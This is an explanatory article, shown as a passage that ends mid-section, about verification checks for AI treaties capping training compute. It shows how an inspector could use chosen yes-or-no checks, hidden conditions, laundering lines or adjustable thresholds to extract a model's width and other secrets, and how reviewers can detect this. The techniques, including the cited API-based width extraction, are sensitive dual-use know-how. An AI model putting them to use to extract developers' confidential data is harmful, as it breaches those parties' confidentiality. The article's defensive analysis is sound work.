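# How inspector-chosen compliance checks can expose AI model secrets, and how to limit them

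## What a verification check is and who writes it

A compliance check on an AI model is a program that reads a developer's confidential records and reports pass or fail. It lets one party to an agreement learn, without seeing the records, whether another party has complied. Such checks are mostly proposed for treaties between rival states, where neither side would open its data centres to the other or take the other's word.

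Suppose two states agree that no training run may use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. This is the strict threshold in a treaty text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, and *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) uses it as a benchmark. The inspecting state sends the other a program that adds up the operations in the logs of a training run. The program prints "pass" only if the total is within the cap and the model's hidden width is at most 8,192. Hidden width is the length of the list of numbers with which a model represents each fragment of text as it moves from layer to layer, and the states never agreed to disclose it. If the program prints "pass", the inspecting state learns that the run was within the cap and that the model is no wider than 8,192. If it prints "fail",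 the inspecting state can't tell which condition failed, but it can then submit a version that checks only the total. If that version passes, the inspecting state knows that the model is wider than 8,192.

The inspector is the state that demands the evidence; technical papers call it the verifier. The inspected party, also called the prover or host, is the developer or state whose training the inspector wants to examine. The check is the yes-or-no test, called a predicate in logic. The verdict is the check's result, pass or fail, and is the only output the inspector is meant to see. The verification code is the program that computes the verdict from the data. The width condition tests something the rule doesn't limit, so two models that both obey the cap, one 6,000 wide and the other 12,000, can get different verdicts.

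*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, plans for the worst case on both sides. It treats each party as a government colluding with all its companies. The inspected party wants to break the rules, and the inspector wants the other side's weights, code and training data. Both want to avoid getting caught, so an inspector that would never dare to raid a data centre might still slip an extra condition into a long program.

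So far, checks of this kind have been proposed, but no treaty includes them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and asks instead for an independent external auditor to assess whether a company's own safety controls work, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies have agreed to hire those auditors by 31 December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells such audits, criticises the accord for not specifying who qualifies as an auditor.

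### Three places to run a check

A sealed evaluation environment is a small set of computers, cut off from every network, that runs verification code on the confidential data. In Cankaya's version, it sits inside the inspected party's data centre and may fill as little as three server racks. It has at least three clusters from separate supply chains: one that the inspector trusts, one that the inspected party trusts and one that a third party trusts. Every cluster receives the same inputs. Outputs leave the environment only if they match across clusters, and both sides see them. The design uses several clusters because nobody knows how to build a complex chip that two rival states would both trust. Researchers have made hardware trojans by changing only how a chip's silicon is doped, without adding gates or altering the layout, and these are very hard to find even with an electron microscope.

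A trusted execution environment (TEE) builds the seal into the processor. The hardware isolates or encrypts the memory in which a program runs, so the machine's owner cannot read it. As the program loads, the chip computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes, and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote party can then compare the signed hash with the hash of the code it agreed to. Gloria Z notes that Apple, Google and WhatsApp already have private AI services built this way, so this is the one of the three settings already in commercial use. A TEE is weaker between rival states, because the inspected party holds the chips and can attack them physically, and whoever controls the manufacturer's keys could in principle forge a signed hash for a program that never ran.

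With a zero-knowledge proof, the two sides don't need a shared machine. The inspected party runs the check on its own computers and produces a mathematical proof that the verdict is right. Formally, it proves that it knows hidden data w for which C(x, w) = y, where C is the check, x is an input and y is the verdict, all of them public. The proof reveals nothing about w beyond what x and y already imply.

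Cankaya treats such proofs as a fallback until they mature. Proving one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (fragments of text) with zkLLM, a proof system made for language models, took 803 seconds on a single A100 processor. Standard proof systems for neural networks also pose a problem for anyone worried about width, because they hide the weights but write the architecture into the public program C, down to the number of layers and attention heads. The inspector would therefore have much of what it wanted before requesting any check. One newer system also hides the architecture, but it works only for convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images, and it still reveals the model's approximate scale.

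### One inspection, from commitment to verdict

Cankaya's reference architecture separates capturing evidence from judging it. A network tap on the cable between a group of AI servers and the outside continuously hashes all traffic without interpreting it. The hashes are commitments that fix the record without revealing it. Nobody can feasibly produce different data later with the same hash. A splitter in the optical fibre sends the hashes simultaneously to the inspector and the inspected party, which recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap sent nothing else. The inspected party also keeps the plaintext, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest that matches hashes to files and requests.

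Judging can wait for months. It goes like this:

1. The inspector picks a random sample of hashes and sends its challenge into the evaluation environment over a one-way link.
2. The inspected party supplies the matching plaintext, the manifest entries and whatever the clusters need to repeat the computation, such as the exact weights, the software versions and the batch size.
3. Each cluster checks the plaintext against the hashes. If data is missing or does not match, the inspected party has failed the challenge.
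4. Each cluster re-runs the computation. A result that differs from the record leads to an investigation, since a false declaration and a technical fault look alike at this point.
5. The verification code examines the reconstructed workload. Was it training, or the use of a finished model? Is the model on the approved list? Did anyone use it for a forbidden purpose?
6. The clusters compare verdicts. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation starts, though a deliberate fault can itself carry a signal to the inspector.
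7. The verdict goes to both sides through equipment that strips out timing and other stray signals. By default it is minimal: the challenged hashes if all is well, or the hashes of the suspicious data if not.

Cankaya follows a single request to a finished model, but the clusters can replay training steps too.

Nobody has to decide what to ask about the model until the fifth step, and the design deliberately leaves that choice open. The environment can run arbitrary programs and receive them at any time, including new programs for old records. Cankaya prescribes neither the software nor the criteria. A small secure device can confirm that both sides have signed the code before it runs, which gives the inspected party a veto. The two parties would have to negotiate who drafts the program and how long the other side gets to read it.

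Nuclear arms control has a precedent for drafting a check jointly. CIVET is an information barrier, equipment that measures a classified object and shows only pass or fail. It runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect. Joint drafting will be harder for AI. A short program can count operations, but judging what a model was used for may take another language model, which nobody can read line by line. In Agentic Witnessing, a scheme Cankaya cites, a language model reads the private files and returns true, false, unsure or error.

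The openness has a practical motive. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that much of the work is the same whatever the rule, since verifiers have to establish which models, data and code a developer used and then run the desired tests on them. Negotiators can therefore start building the verification system before they have settled the rules. But a system that can test any rule can also be used to answer any question, and Baker and colleagues list the exposure of sensitive information among the potential harms of verification. They add that many of the technologies still have to be built or stress-tested.

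Random sampling makes this problem more pressing because it requires many checks. If a share p of the records is false and the test always detects a false record, checking n randomly chosen records will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Checking 300 records gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one if 1 per cent are false; if only 0.1 per cent are false, the same chance requires about 3,000. Cankaya concludes that sampling becomes useful at hundreds to thousands of checks per audit period. Unless the parties agree to release one verdict for a whole sample, the inspector will receive hundreds of verdicts and could use each check to learn something beyond compliance.

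### What the seal guarantees

The program with the width condition would run normally in all three settings. In the evaluation environment, the three clusters would compute the same verdict and so release it. A TEE would sign the correct hash, and a zero-knowledge proof would be valid. In each case the inspected party could be confident, as far as the setting is sound, that the agreed program ran and that only its output left, but the inspector would still have learned about the width.

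Gloria Z points out that a TEE's assurance that a specific program is running "does not say anything about whether the code is policy-adherent". Someone who stores photos with an online service, for example, can verify that its code runs unaltered. Depending on what the code does, this may guarantee their privacy or guarantee that the service keeps all their personal data. Under a treaty, the inspected party has the same problem with code that the inspector wrote.

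Even the narrower guarantee, that the agreed program ran, can be incomplete. A threshold may be a run-time parameter, a value someone supplies when the check runs rather than when the parties agree on the check. A hash of the code alone does not cover that value, so an inspector could change it from 8,192 to 10,000 and the hash would still match. Gloria Z writes that leaving such inputs out of the hash, including launch arguments and environment settings, is perhaps the most likely way for a TEE design to fail.

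### The facts worth protecting

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which a developer declares a workload, a data centre that both sides trust repeats it, and the inspector learns only whether the declaration was correct. Scher and Thiergart expect that the same data centre could also confirm the model's architecture, its evaluation results and "effectively all other information about the workload" by giving concise answers to governance-related questions without revealing the underlying data.

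This is convincing for weights, because a large model has billions of them and a yes or no about one property reveals almost nothing about them. Architecture is different, because the secret is hardly longer than the answer. If the inspector assumes that the width is a multiple of 128 and at most 32,768, there are only 256 possible values. Eight bits are enough to identify the right one, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Cankaya, writing about stray signals from the evaluation environment, warns that even "single-digit bits of leakage can be consequential", and the bits are just as useful to a rival if they leak through verdicts instead of radio signals.

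Developers guard these facts. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, training compute, data set construction and training method, citing competition and safety. Scher and Thiergart suggest that in some futures code, with the weights and architecture it contains, could be as sensitive to a government as the location of its nuclear weapons.

Width and depth (the number of layers) matter partly because an inspector can use them to work out other facts about the model. In a standard transformer, the design behind most large language models, the number of parameters is roughly 12 × depth × width², and training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 therefore has about 64 billion parameters. If the inspector also knows that training used the full 10^24 operations, they can calculate that the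 model was trained on about 2.6 trillion tokens. Many models send each token through only a few of a larger set of parallel sub-networks, called experts. For these models, the calculation requires the number of parameters used per token, which the number of experts helps the inspector estimate. The number of experts also shows how the developer trades the model's size against the cost of running it.

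A rival can use the token count to learn how long it is worth training a model of that size. The data mix is the share of code, scientific text, other languages and so on in the training material, and the training method includes choices such as how much reinforcement learning follows the first phase. Developers make these choices through expensive experiments, and a competitor who learns the results can skip some of them. The data mix and training method are probably the most valuable items on the list, since they can stay secret even when a developer publishes its weights. Published weights reveal a model's width, depth and number of experts, so these are worth protecting only for closed models.

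Companies have already had to defend the width of those models once. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the public interface to recover it for several OpenAI models, at a cost of under 20 dollars for two of the older ones. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the method harder. A check that runs directly on the confidential data bypasses those changes.

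However, checks cannot exclude every question about architecture. One of Cankaya's hypothetical rules would forbid frontier models that reason in internal numbers instead of readable text, and an inspector could not enforce it without asking something about how the model is built. A fair check for that rule would distinguish readable from unreadable reasoning and give the same result regardless of width.

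## How a series of yes-or-no checks finds out a secret

An inspector who can choose the threshold in a width check needs only eight checks to find the width exactly. Suppose the width is a multiple of 128 between 4,096 and 32,768, which leaves 225 candidates. The inspector starts near the middle of the list, with a check that passes if the width is at most 18,432. Either verdict rules out about half the candidates, and the next threshold goes in the middle of those that remain. If the model is as wide as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model for which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a width of 7,168, the search goes like this:

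| Check | Passes if the width is at most | Verdict | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,432 | pass | 113 |
| 2 | 11,264 | pass | 57 |
| 3 | 7,680 | pass | 29 |
| 4 | 5,888 | fail | 14 |
| 5 | 6,784 | fail | 7 |
| 6 | 7,296 | pass | 4 |
| 7 | 7,040 | fail | 2 |
| 8 | 7,168 | pass | 1 |

If each program must also include an agreed condition, such as the cap of 10^24 operations, the inspector first runs a program that checks only the cap. Once that passes, only the width can make a later check fail.

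Seven checks can't guarantee success, because seven verdicts can come out in only 2^7 = 128 ways and there are 225 candidates to tell apart. If all the candidates are equally likely, learning the width provides log₂ 225, or about 7.8, bits of information. A much longer list needs relatively few extra checks. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) recounts a game described by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, in which one player thinks of a number up to one million and the other finds it by repeatedly halving the range. Twenty questions are enough, although the list is more than 4,000 times as long as the list of widths.

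Researchers have used the same method to get other numbers out of language models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) considered an interface that shows only which token the model chose. They could find a token's hidden score by raising and lowering a bias on that token until the model's choice changed. This took ten queries per score and gave about seven bits of precision.

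The list of 225 candidates is a reasonable assumption for large models. Graphics processors work most efficiently on matrices that divide into blocks of 128 by 256 numbers, according to *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* (2024), so designers have reason to choose multiples of 128. Many choose multiples of 1,024, including the widths in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and *GLM-5* (2026), which are 5,120 and 6,144. An inspector who considers only multiples of 1,024 has 29 candidates and needs five checks.

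That is risky, because one of the LLaMA models has a width of 6,656, which is a multiple of 128 but not of 1,024. An inspector who used only multiples of 1,024 as thresholds would conclude that the width was 7,168. A sixth check, with a threshold of 7,040, would expose the mistake. Smaller models can have widths outside the range, such as the 2,304, 2,560 and 2,688 listed in *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026).

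The inspector may also have outside information. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the size of closed models from how many obscure facts they can recall, to within a factor of about three either way. In a standard transformer of known depth, the number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so this estimate would narrow the width to a range whose top is about three times its bottom. For example, the range from 6,144 to 18,432 holds 97 candidates, fewer than half the original number, and takes seven checks to search, one fewer than before.

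### Does it help to fix the checks in advance?

The search in the table uses adaptive questioning, meaning that the inspector chooses each threshold based on earlier verdicts. An inspector who had to name all eight thresholds before the first verdict would learn much less. The best choice would be to space them evenly, dividing the 225 candidates into nine groups of 25. The inspector would then learn only which group contains the width. Because the nine groups are equally likely, this gives log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits of information.

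To be sure of finding the width with fixed thresholds, the inspector would need 224 of them, one between each pair of neighbouring candidates. A halving search uses only eight thresholds on any one model, but across all possible models it might use any of the 224. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (Boreale and Pampaloni, 2015) proves that, when answers contain no random error, a fixed list never needs more questions than the number of different questions the adaptive plan might use, so 224 is the most the inspector could need here.

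A treaty rule that makes inspectors submit their checks early works for thresholds but fails if the inspector can write other kinds of check. The inspector can number the candidate widths from 0 to 224 and write each number in binary, with eight digits. The width 7,168 is number 24, or 00011000. The inspector then submits eight checks, one per digit, each of which passes if its digit is 1. The last check passes if the width is an odd multiple of 128. No check depends on an earlier verdict, so the parties could fix all eight checks years before the inspection, and the verdicts would still reveal the exact width.

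Boreale and Pampaloni also showed that, with no limit on the number of questions, adaptive and fixed questioning can reveal the same maximum amount, which depends only on which secrets the permitted questions can tell apart. Adaptive questioning can therefore expose a secret sooner, but only a secret that the permitted checks could eventually expose anyway. Fixing the list of checks early is useful mainly because it gives the other side time to review it.

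Limiting the size of each disclosure does not solve the problem either. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, describe a policy that lets a shop's system release at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. Because the policy does not specify who picks the digits, an attacker can ask for different ones each time and assemble the whole number from a few purchases without breaking the policy.

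### Short secrets and long ones

Like width, the rest of a model's configuration takes few bits to specify. A hypothetical range of 33 to 96 layers gives 64 possible depths, or 6 bits. A choice of 128, 256, 384 or 512 experts adds 2 bits. Combined with the 225 widths, these give 57,600 possible configurations, or 15.8 bits, so sixteen well-chosen checks can identify any one of them.

These ranges are made up, but real models come close to them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 40 layers and 384 experts, and Kimi K3, a much larger model, has 93 layers according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Some real models have 160 or 288 experts, which the list above leaves out. Allowing every multiple of 32 up to 512 would cover them and raise the total to 17.8 bits, and the inspector would then need two more checks. The inspector might need fewer checks in practice, since wide models tend to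 be deep and some combinations are much less likely than others.

A large model's weights hold too much information to extract one verdict at a time. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Li cites estimates that a language model stores between two and four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Even at two bits per parameter, the weights would hold 5.6 trillion bits, and an inspector who got one verdict every second would need about 177,000 years to extract them.

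A cap on the number of checks can therefore protect the weights while leaving the architecture exposed. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, warns that an inspector could use a yes-or-no auditor as a "Boolean Oracle" and extract a secret of L bits in L queries. The scheme's cap of about 80 bits per session is far too low to reconstruct weights or a 256-bit encryption key, but high enough to reveal five of the configurations above. The exact shares of the data mix might take many bits to write down, but a competitor may only want to know whether code makes up more than a third of the training material, which takes one check.

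### What an unlikely verdict reveals

The halving search gets nearly a full bit from each check because both verdicts are about equally likely. A predictable verdict provides much less information on average. If the inspector is 99 per cent sure that a model will pass, a pass provides log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.014 bits and a fail provides log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 6.6 bits. The average, weighted by probability, is about 0.08 bits.

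Such averages can make a dangerous check look harmless. With 225 equally likely widths, a check that fails only if the width is exactly 7,168 reveals 0.04 bits on average, but if it fails, the inspector learns the exact width. Bielova points out in *Dynamic Leakage* that most measures of leakage average over all of a program's outputs, so they do not show what an attacker learns from one particular output. A reviewer should therefore work out what the less likely verdict would reveal, even if it will probably never occur.

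The figures also depend on what the inspector already believes, which the inspected party can only guess. Macdonald and Kemp (2018) faced this problem with nuclear warhead inspections in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, and split the inspector's average learning into two parts. The warheads' owner can calculate the first part, "natural learning", from the measurement and the warheads' true properties, without knowing anything about the inspector. The second part, "corrective learning", measures how far the inspector's expectations were from the truth.

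Suppose an inspector expects 99 per cent of a developer's models to pass a check, but half of them fail. The natural learning is one bit per model, and the corrective learning adds another 2.3 bits. An inspector with badly mistaken beliefs can therefore learn a lot from a check that the developer considered minor. Macdonald and Kemp found that the inspector learns at least the natural amount on average, but there is no general upper bound. To be safe without guessing the inspector's beliefs, the developer needs checks whose verdicts reveal nothing about a compliant model except that it complies.

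### The same-verdict test

A check meets that requirement if every compliant model gets the same verdict. This is a special case of a definition that computer scientists use for programs that release part of a secret. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a program that may reveal only whether a secret number is odd or even. The program is secure if any two even numbers produce the same visible output, and so do any two odd numbers. A treaty rule likewise divides models into compliant and non-compliant ones, and the inspector is entitled to learn which group a model belongs to. If two compliant models can get different verdicts, the check also tests something beyond the rule.

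Let R(m) = 1 if model m complies with the rule, and let C(m) be the check's verdict on m. The test requires that C(m) = C(m′) whenever R(m) = R(m′) = 1.

If every check passes this test, adaptive questioning no longer threatens compliant parties. All compliant models get the same first verdict, so the inspector chooses the same second check for all of them, which again gives the same verdict, and so on. No number of checks lets the inspector tell one compliant model from another, whatever the inspector believed at the start, and there is no need to count bits.

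Physicists have built a nuclear inspection on the same principle. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) compares hidden objects by shining neutrons through them onto detectors that record hits as bubbles. The owner first exposes the detectors to the complement of a genuine object's image. A second genuine object then brings every detector to the same expected total, which is the total it would reach with nothing in the beam. The inspector could have predicted this uniform result, so it reveals nothing about the object's design. The physicists tested the idea on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes, not on real warheads.

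A reviewer can reject a check by finding just one pair of compliant models that would get different verdicts. Approving a check is harder because it takes an argument that covers every compliant model. Boreale and Pampaloni proved that even deciding whether any single permitted question reveals anything is NP-hard, so no known method can do this quickly for all programs. The reasoning is often easy for short checks, though, as in these three examples under a treaty whose only rule is the cap of 10^24 operations.

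**Compute is below the cap.** Every compliant model passes, so the check is acceptable. But if the inspector lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^23, a compliant run of 4 × 10^23 operations passes and one of 8 × 10^23 fails. Only the threshold has changed, but the program now tests for something beyond the rule. Raising the threshold to 2 × 10^24 is harmless to compliant models, since they all still pass, but the check will miss some violations.

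**Width is above N.** This check is unacceptable for any N, such as 8,192, that separates two widths a compliant model could have. If N is below or above all possible widths, the check passes the test but is useless, because everyone knows the verdict beforehand.

**The developer used no reinforcement learning.** A developer can stay under the cap with or without reinforcement learning, so this check fails the test too. The answer could be valuable. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* recounts that technical commentators attributed the model's low cost partly to a training process that relied heavily on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning does use compute, which the treaty limits, but the verification code can add those operations to the total without reporting whether there were any.

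Under a treaty that banned reinforcement learning, the third check would be acceptable and the first would not. The test judges a check against a particular rule, so it can't protect a party that has agreed to a rule written to extract information.

### Where the test falls short

The test as stated assumes exact measurements. Suppose the count of operations has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. A run at half the cap will almost never fail, but a run at 99 per cent of the cap will fail about three times in ten. An inspector who can repeat the measurement a hundred times can tell from the number of fails how close the run came to the cap. When errors are random, the test must therefore require that every compliant model have the same probability of each verdict. Philippe and colleagues impose this condition on their detectors, requiring that neither the signal nor the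 noise carry information about the object.

Errors also do little to stop a search for a secret such as width. If at most one verdict in the whole series is wrong, the inspector can submit each threshold twice, and a third time if the verdicts disagree, which finds the width in at most 17 checks instead of eight. If the inspector can ask any yes-or-no question, 12 are enough, by a formula that *Error-Tolerant Exact Query Learning of Finite Set Partitions with Same-Cluster Oracle* (2023) reviews. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) explains that, in Ulam's game of guessing a number up to one million, allowing one false answer raises the number of questions needed from 20 to 25. Repeating a check helps only if the error is random, because a program that miscounts in the same way every time will repeat its wrong verdict.

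Boreale and Pampaloni give an example in which noise makes even less difference. An attacker tries to find one patient's record among ten, using two questions about postcode, age and date of discharge. Truthful answers reveal 2.45 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the record. If the hospital randomly shifts the reported age by up to a year, the answers still reveal 2.31 bits.

The test does not protect non-compliant parties. Suppose a check passes if compute is within the cap or the width is at most 8,192. Every compliant model meets the first condition, so the check is acceptable. But if a developer has exceeded the cap, the verdict depends on the width, and the inspector can find the width in eight checks by changing the threshold. The neutron system has the same weakness, since a fake warhead leaves a visible pattern on the detectors. Philippe and colleagues see this as a possible deterrent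 to cheating. Under an AI treaty, exposing secrets this way could be a harsh penalty for a developer that exceeded the cap by 1 per cent because of a faulty log.

The parties could also require that all non-compliant models get the same verdict. This stricter requirement would rule out the hidden width condition, but also every check that catches only some violations, such as a compute check with a threshold of 2 × 10^24. The only useful check left would be one that tests the whole rule exactly, and one program may not be able to do that for a rule with several parts.

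A check can pass the test on any given day and still reveal too much when the inspector repeats it. For example, a treaty might set a second threshold, at 10^23 operations, above which a run is still legal but gets closer inspection. The inspector has to know which side of this threshold a run is on. A strict reading of the test forbids this check, because runs on both sides are compliant, but the parties can apply the test to each side separately. One verdict then reveals at most the one bit they agreed to disclose.

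If the inspector runs the check every week for a year, the verdicts show in which week the run crossed the threshold. There are 53 possible outcomes, counting a run that never crosses it, so the series can reveal up to 5.7 bits. If the inspector also knows when training started, a crossing after ten weeks shows that the developer's computers averaged about 1.7 × 10^16 operations per second, which the treaty never required anyone to disclose. To catch this, a reviewer has to apply the test to the whole series of verdicts. Two runs that both end above the threshold should produce the same series, but they produce different ones if they cross it in different weeks.

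Secrets learned from a developer's earlier models may help an inspector find those of its next model. Mardziel, Alvim and colleagues, in *Quantifying Information Flow for Dynamic Secrets*, studied secrets that change over time and measured how much an observer learns about the way they change. In one of their examples, an observer learns the secret faster if its owner changes it more often, because each change is followed by another observation. Similarly, an inspector who has found the widths of several of a developer's models may notice that all are multiples of 1,024, and could then find the next model's width with five checks instead of eight.

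## How to read verification code for hidden questions

Before applying the same-verdict test, a reviewer needs to work out which facts about a model can change a check's verdict. In a real program, the line that determines the verdict may be far from the line that returns "pass" or "fail". The program below checks only compliance with the cap of 10^24 operations, but an inspector could make it test something else by changing a line or two.

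```
CAP = 10^24

check(log):
    if hash(log) != COMMITTED_HASH:
        return FAIL
    total = 0
    for step in log.steps:
        for m in step.multiplications:
            total = total + 2 * m.rows * m.inner * m.columns
    if total <= CAP:
        return PASS
    return FAIL
```

The program first compares the log with the hash recorded during training, so the developer cannot hand in a different log. It then adds up the operations. Almost all the work in training is matrix multiplication. Each combination of row, inner position and column takes one multiplication and one addition, hence the factor of 2.

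This honest program reads the hidden width because the width is a dimension of most of the matrices. The program that Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* also needs the width, because it calculates the operations in each training step from a private description of the architecture. A ban on any mention of width would therefore block honest checks. The reviewer has to find out whether the width can affect the verdict other than through the total.

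### Working backwards from the verdict

A reviewer can work out what a program tests as follows:

1. Before opening the code, write down from the treaty alone what the verdict may reveal. Here it is whether the run used more than 10^24 operations.
2. List everything the inspector could receive, including error messages, confidence scores, explanations and the absence of an answer.
3. Trace each outcome back through the code. Replace every variable with the calculation that produced it, until only facts from the original log, constants from the agreement and run-time parameters remain.
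4. Find out who supplies each run-time parameter and what values it can take.
5. Look for two compliant models that would get different outcomes, varying one protected fact at a time.
6. Run the program on made-up logs for many such pairs, to catch what the reading missed.

Tracing back through the honest program gives a single formula. The program returns PASS if the log matches its hash and the sum of 2 × rows × inner × columns over all multiplications is at most 10^24. It has no run-time parameters, and every compliant developer who hands over the genuine log will pass.

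Listing the outputs can reveal a leak unrelated to the pass condition. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the proof for each step shows that the running total is still below the agreed maximum, but it also makes that total public. An inspector can compare the totals at two steps to learn how many operations a step takes. The number of tokens per step is often round and guessable, and dividing the operations per step by six times that number gives the number of parameters. The designers accept that an inspector can infer the number of layers, so for a standard transformer the inspector could also calculate the width, which the design is supposed to hide. Keeping the running total private and publishing only whether it is below the maximum would fix this.

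Testing the program on made-up logs takes little time. At one second per log, the 57,600 combinations of width, depth and number of experts from the earlier example would take 16 hours. This would catch any program that reacts to the configuration alone, but it would miss a condition that also depends on something the testers held constant, such as the share of code in the training data.

The inspected party's reviewers can also reveal secrets through their objections. If a developer objects to a limit of 256 experts but accepts a limit of 512, the inspector can guess how many experts its model has. The developer is safer objecting to every condition that distinguishes one compliant model from another, whether or not it would affect the developer's own model.

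### Extra conditions and altered data

The simplest hidden question is an extra condition in the final test:

```
    if total <= CAP and log.width <= 8192:
        return PASS
```

When the reviewer traces PASS back, the width appears on its own as well as inside the total. Deleting the condition repairs the program. An inspector who expects a careful review might instead leave the final test alone and insert a line above it:

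```
    total = CAP * log.width / 8192
    if total <= CAP:
        return PASS
```

The new line overwrites the true count with a number that depends only on the width, so the program passes if the width is at most 8,192 and fails otherwise. Someone who compared only the final test with the treaty would approve the program.

Computer scientists call a permitted release of secret information *declassification*, and they call this kind of trick a *laundering attack*. Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, give the example of a program that may publish a company's average salary. The average doesn't show who earns what, because swapping two people's salaries leaves it unchanged. But if the program first overwrites every salary with one employee's, the "average" it publishes is that employee's salary.

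Their definition, *delimited release*, rules this out. The permitted releases are a list of calculations on the original data. Whenever two sets of data agree on everything public and give the same results for every listed calculation, the program must produce the same visible output for both. With one permitted release e and a check C, this means that for any two models m and m′:

if e(m) = e(m′), then C(m) = C(m′).

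If e is the treaty rule itself, this is the stricter same-verdict test, in which all non-compliant models must also get the same verdict. The salary attack fails this test because two payrolls with the same average can produce different outputs.

The definition evaluates the permitted release on the original data, before the program changes any variables. Suppose the parties write the release for the honest program as `total <= CAP`. Before the loop runs, the total is zero for every model, so this expression has the same value for all of them, and even the honest program breaks the definition when it gives different models different verdicts. Sabelfeld and Myers describe a similar program that replaces a secret number with 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, then tests whether the result is 1. The stated release is whether the secret equals 1, but an observer learns whether it is odd. They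 fix this by changing the stated release to whether the secret is odd. Likewise, the release for the compute check has to name the sum of operations over all the steps in the original log, which is the formula the reviewer gets by tracing back from the verdict.

In Sabelfeld and Myers's model, markings in the program's own text list the permitted releases. This would be bad for a treaty, because an inspector who wrote the program would also write the permissions. Sabelfeld and Sands show that even a marking in a branch that never runs can authorise the same release elsewhere in the program. Sabelfeld and Myers mention that programmers could declare the releases separately, and under a treaty both parties should agree on that list first. If the log also contains other companies' secrets, those companies may need to consent too. *Decentralized Delimited Release* extends the approach to data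 with several owners.

A permission can also be broader than it looks. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that if a function never gives two values the same result, permission to release the result amounts to permission to release the value. A program that released a hash of the width would reveal the width, because an inspector could hash all 225 candidates and see which one matched.

### Thresholds the inspector supplies

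The next version never mentions the width. It only turns the cap into a run-time parameter:

```
check(log, threshold):
    ...
    if total <= threshold:
        return PASS
```

With a threshold of 10^24 operations, this is the legitimate check. But an inspector who can change the threshold can find a run's total by halving the range of possible values with each check. If the run used between 10^23 and 10^24 operations, eight checks are enough to find the total to within 1 per cent, provided the range is halved on a logarithmic scale.

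Sabelfeld and Myers discuss an electronic wallet that has the same weakness. A shop's program is allowed to check whether the secret balance is at least the price of an item. An attacker adds a loop that tries prices of 8, 4, 2 and 1 in turn, subtracting each from the balance if the customer can afford it. For a balance of 13, the answers are yes, yes, no and yes, so the attacker learns that the balance is 8 + 4 + 1 = 13. Delimited release rejects this loop but accepts a program that makes a single purchase, even if the shop chooses the price. Since the definition covers only one run of one program, it doesn't stop a shop from running the accepted program four times.

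Zdancewic and Myers proposed *robust declassification* in 2001 to deal with attackers who can influence a release. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, define it for programs with "holes", where an attacker can insert code that changes certain values. In a robust program, if the attacker cannot tell two secrets apart with one way of filling the holes, they cannot do it with any other. Attackers therefore learn no more by inserting code than they would by only watching the program.

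The program with the adjustable threshold fails this requirement because lowering the threshold reveals differences between compliant runs that all pass at 10^24. Writing the cap into the program as a constant fixes this, provided the hash both parties approve also covers the constant.

Robustness alone would not protect the developer, though. A program with the fixed condition `log.width <= 8192` is robust because the inspector can't influence it after the parties have agreed on it, but it can still leak information about `log.width`. A reviewer needs delimited release to decide whether that information may be released, and robust declassification to ensure the inspector can't later swap it for other information.

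Sometimes the inspector needs to choose between values, such as a threshold of 10^23 for closer inspection and the cap of 10^24. Myers and colleagues allow for this with an operation called *endorsement*, which marks a value from an untrusted source as acceptable. In their example, a customer chooses which of two pieces of information to buy. The analysis assumes that the customer's choice does no harm, so under a treaty the reviewer would have to check every value the inspector could choose. This is practical if the program accepts only the two thresholds, but not if it accepts any number.

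The honest program should also take `COMMITTED_HASH` from the record that both sides already hold. If the inspector could supply the hash at run time, and the program hashed a short file containing only the model's configuration, the inspector could submit the hash of a guess and see whether it passed. Myers and colleagues describe a similar attack on a password checker, in which the attacker substitutes another secret for the password and tests guesses against it.

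### Samples the inspector chooses

An inspector might propose to save time by counting only some of the steps:

```
check(log, chosen):
    total = 0
    for i in chosen:
        total = total + operations(log.steps[i])
    estimate = total * count(log.steps) / count(chosen)
    if estimate <= CAP:
        return PASS
    return FAIL
```

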